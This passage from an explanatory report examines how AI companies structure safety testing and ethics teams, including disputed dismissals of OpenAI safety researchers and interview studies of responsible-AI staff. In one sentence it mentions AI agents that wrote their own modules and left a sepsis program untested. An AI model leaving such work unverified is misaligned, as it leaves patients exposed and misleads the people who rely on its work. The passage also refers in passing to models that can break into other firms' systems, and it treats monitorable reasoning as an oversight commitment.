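Google DeepMind separates the testers from the builders more clearly. According to Google's technical reports on its Gemini models, the development team runs its own tests while it improves a model. A group outside that team then runs "assurance evaluations" on data the developers have not seen, and shares only general findings with them so that nobody can train the model to pass. Under the company's Frontier Safety Framework, internal councils of senior staff, including the AGI Safety Council led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, review the plan when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. These councils, which act on the test results, are less independent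 than the testers.

At all three companies, specialists supply the evidence and executives usually make the decision. A specialist who disagrees has to take the objection to a board or a trust, whose members meet occasionally and know the models less well than the specialist does.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

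OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details. It also said that each of the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

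The three describe separate and much smaller matters. Korbak says a manager told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, and says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes.

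In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking a story about Astra to the press. They ask OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, to keep its models monitorable and to write down how staff may work with safety organisations. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. One of its research leaders wrote in an internal memo that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

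The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company whose models can break into other firms' systems has good reason to be strict about secrets, and employment law and privacy may limit what it can say about former staff. But according to the letter, the company was writing rules for an investigation as it went along, which is hard to reconcile with "clear policies". An independent reviewer could check whether those rules predate the messages Korbak and Balesni sent. If they do, OpenAI's account would be much stronger. METR has seen part of the correspondence but declined to comment on the dismissals.

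Even a justified dismissal can discourage other specialists if they don't know the reason for it. Suppose a researcher is about to tell an auditor that a test was badly designed, but has heard that OpenAI dismissed a colleague over contact with auditors. If the researcher doesn't know which message led to the dismissal, the safe choice is to send nothing. A written rule about what staff may share would help, as would having someone outside a safety specialist's chain of command review any dismissal of that specialist.

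### Why ethics staff had to persuade

The best-known interview studies of responsible-AI staff predate most of these events and describe people with far less formal standing than the testers at a frontier developer.

Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury (2021) interviewed 26 industry practitioners for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. Many said their companies acted on AI harms mainly when outsiders complained, and that nobody was clearly accountable for the results. Staff who worked on these harms often found that their employer rewarded other work.

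Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) spoke to about two dozen people in and around technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. They call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to win support for their work as well as do it. Product teams worked towards launch dates and saw requests to examine possible harms as delays. Companies also judged teams by metrics such as how many people used a feature, and the benefit of avoiding a harm was hard to measure. Ethics specialists who had no power over a launch and no metrics to support their case had to rely on the product manager's goodwill.

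That goodwill came from particular managers, and companies reorganised often. When a manager who had learned to trust the specialist moved away, the specialist had to earn a new manager's trust. Raising a problem also put the specialist's own reputation at risk, and Ali and colleagues found that this risk weighed most on people from marginalised groups.

A specialist's power to delay a launch depends heavily on who has to persuade whom. In a hypothetical case, a specialist wants to postpone a feature for a week of testing and needs the product manager, the lead engineer, the designer and the head of marketing to agree. If each agrees 80% of the time, independently of the others, the specialist gets the week only 41% of the time (0.8 to the fourth power). If the feature instead cannot launch without the specialist's signature, the testing happens unless the other four persuade the specialist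 to skip it, even if the specialist is no more knowledgeable or better liked than before.

Engineers may not see ethics work as their job. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers built components that others would combine into products. They often felt that questions about harm belonged to whoever came before or after them in the chain, or that they had no means of answering those questions. The AI agents that wrote their own modules and left the finished sepsis program untested behaved similarly, but the engineers' reason was partly sound, because someone who writes a general tool for recognising faces can't know every police force that will use it. If a company dissolves its ethics team and tells engineers to take over, this evidence suggests that they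 may sincerely believe the work isn't theirs.

These are small samples of people who agreed to talk, most of whom cared about ethics, and the managers who refused their requests would tell the story differently. Still, three groups of researchers heard similar things from different people, and their account closely matches the recording of Montgomery's meeting at Microsoft, in which an employee appealed on behalf of society and a manager under pressure to ship said no.

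Specialists who advise companies mostly favour combining a central team with duties elsewhere in the company. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* reports the views of 12 experts on whether companies should centralise the management of responsible AI (RAI). Half agreed that they should, but 11 of the 12 described an arrangement that combined the two. Intel, for example, had a central council that reviewed projects throughout their development, and an Intel researcher recommended adding RAI champions in business units. Belona Sonna of the organisation AfroLeadership strongly disagreed with centralising, arguing that a single review process can suit complex projects badly and leaves out the people who build the system.

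The panel offers opinions, and several members held responsible-AI posts. Its most useful advice is about decision rights, without which a central team has "the responsibility but none of the authority" it needs. Intel's council and Microsoft's old ethics team might look alike on an organisation chart, and their difference in authority would become clear only when one of them objected to a launch.

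### Integration or quiet downgrading

A company will announce that its safety work continues whether it wants to move that work closer to its engineers or do less of it, so the announcement is almost no evidence of which it intends. Better evidence takes about a year to appear.

| What to look for | If the company has integrated the work | If it has downgraded the work |
|---|---|---|
| The old team's tasks | Each has a named owner within weeks | Some have no owner, or "everyone" |
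| The people | Most still spend most of their time on safety a year later | They have drifted to product work or left |
| Promised money and computing power | The amount moves with the work, and someone reports on it | Nobody mentions it again |
| Power over launches | A named person can delay one, and sometimes does | Specialists advise, and launches keep their dates |
| Product staff's appraisals | Missed safety problems count against them | Only speed and usage count |
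| Published tests | As detailed as before, and finished before release | Shorter, later or missing |
| Bad news | Staff can take it to the board or an outside reviewer | It stops with the manager responsible for the launch |

Outsiders can check published tests and some departures, but they usually need the company's help to check the rest. A departing employee's complaint is moderately informative. People who feel ignored are more likely to speak, while those who own shares in the company or hope to work there again have reasons to stay quiet.

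After a company dissolves its safety team, publicly delaying a launch for safety reasons is one of the more telling signs that it integrated the team's work rather than downgraded it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all dissolved teams had their work integrated, and that 60% of the companies that integrated it delay a launch this way within two years, compared with 15% of those that downgraded it. A delay would then raise the chance of integration from 50% to 80% (0.30 ÷ 0.375), and two years without one would lower it to 32%. A company with unusually safe products would also have no delays, so their absence is not enough to conclude that it downgraded the work.

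By these signs, Superalignment appears to have been downgraded. Its leaders left, its computing power apparently never arrived, and about half the people doing related work had gone within months, though OpenAI later rebuilt some of the research with new staff. The evidence on Microsoft is mixed. More people had some responsibility for AI and the central office survived, but the company's own manager said the change was made for speed, and nobody had clearly taken over the hands-on design work. There is too little information about Meta to be confident, and the question matters less there because the team already lacked power.

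Preparedness is the hardest to judge. OpenAI named owners for each risk and stopped some of its training at considerable cost, which counts in favour of integration, but the new reporting line and the unexplained dismissals count against it. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing who recommended the August pause, who approved Astra's release in September, and whether anyone on the Safety Advisory Group objected.
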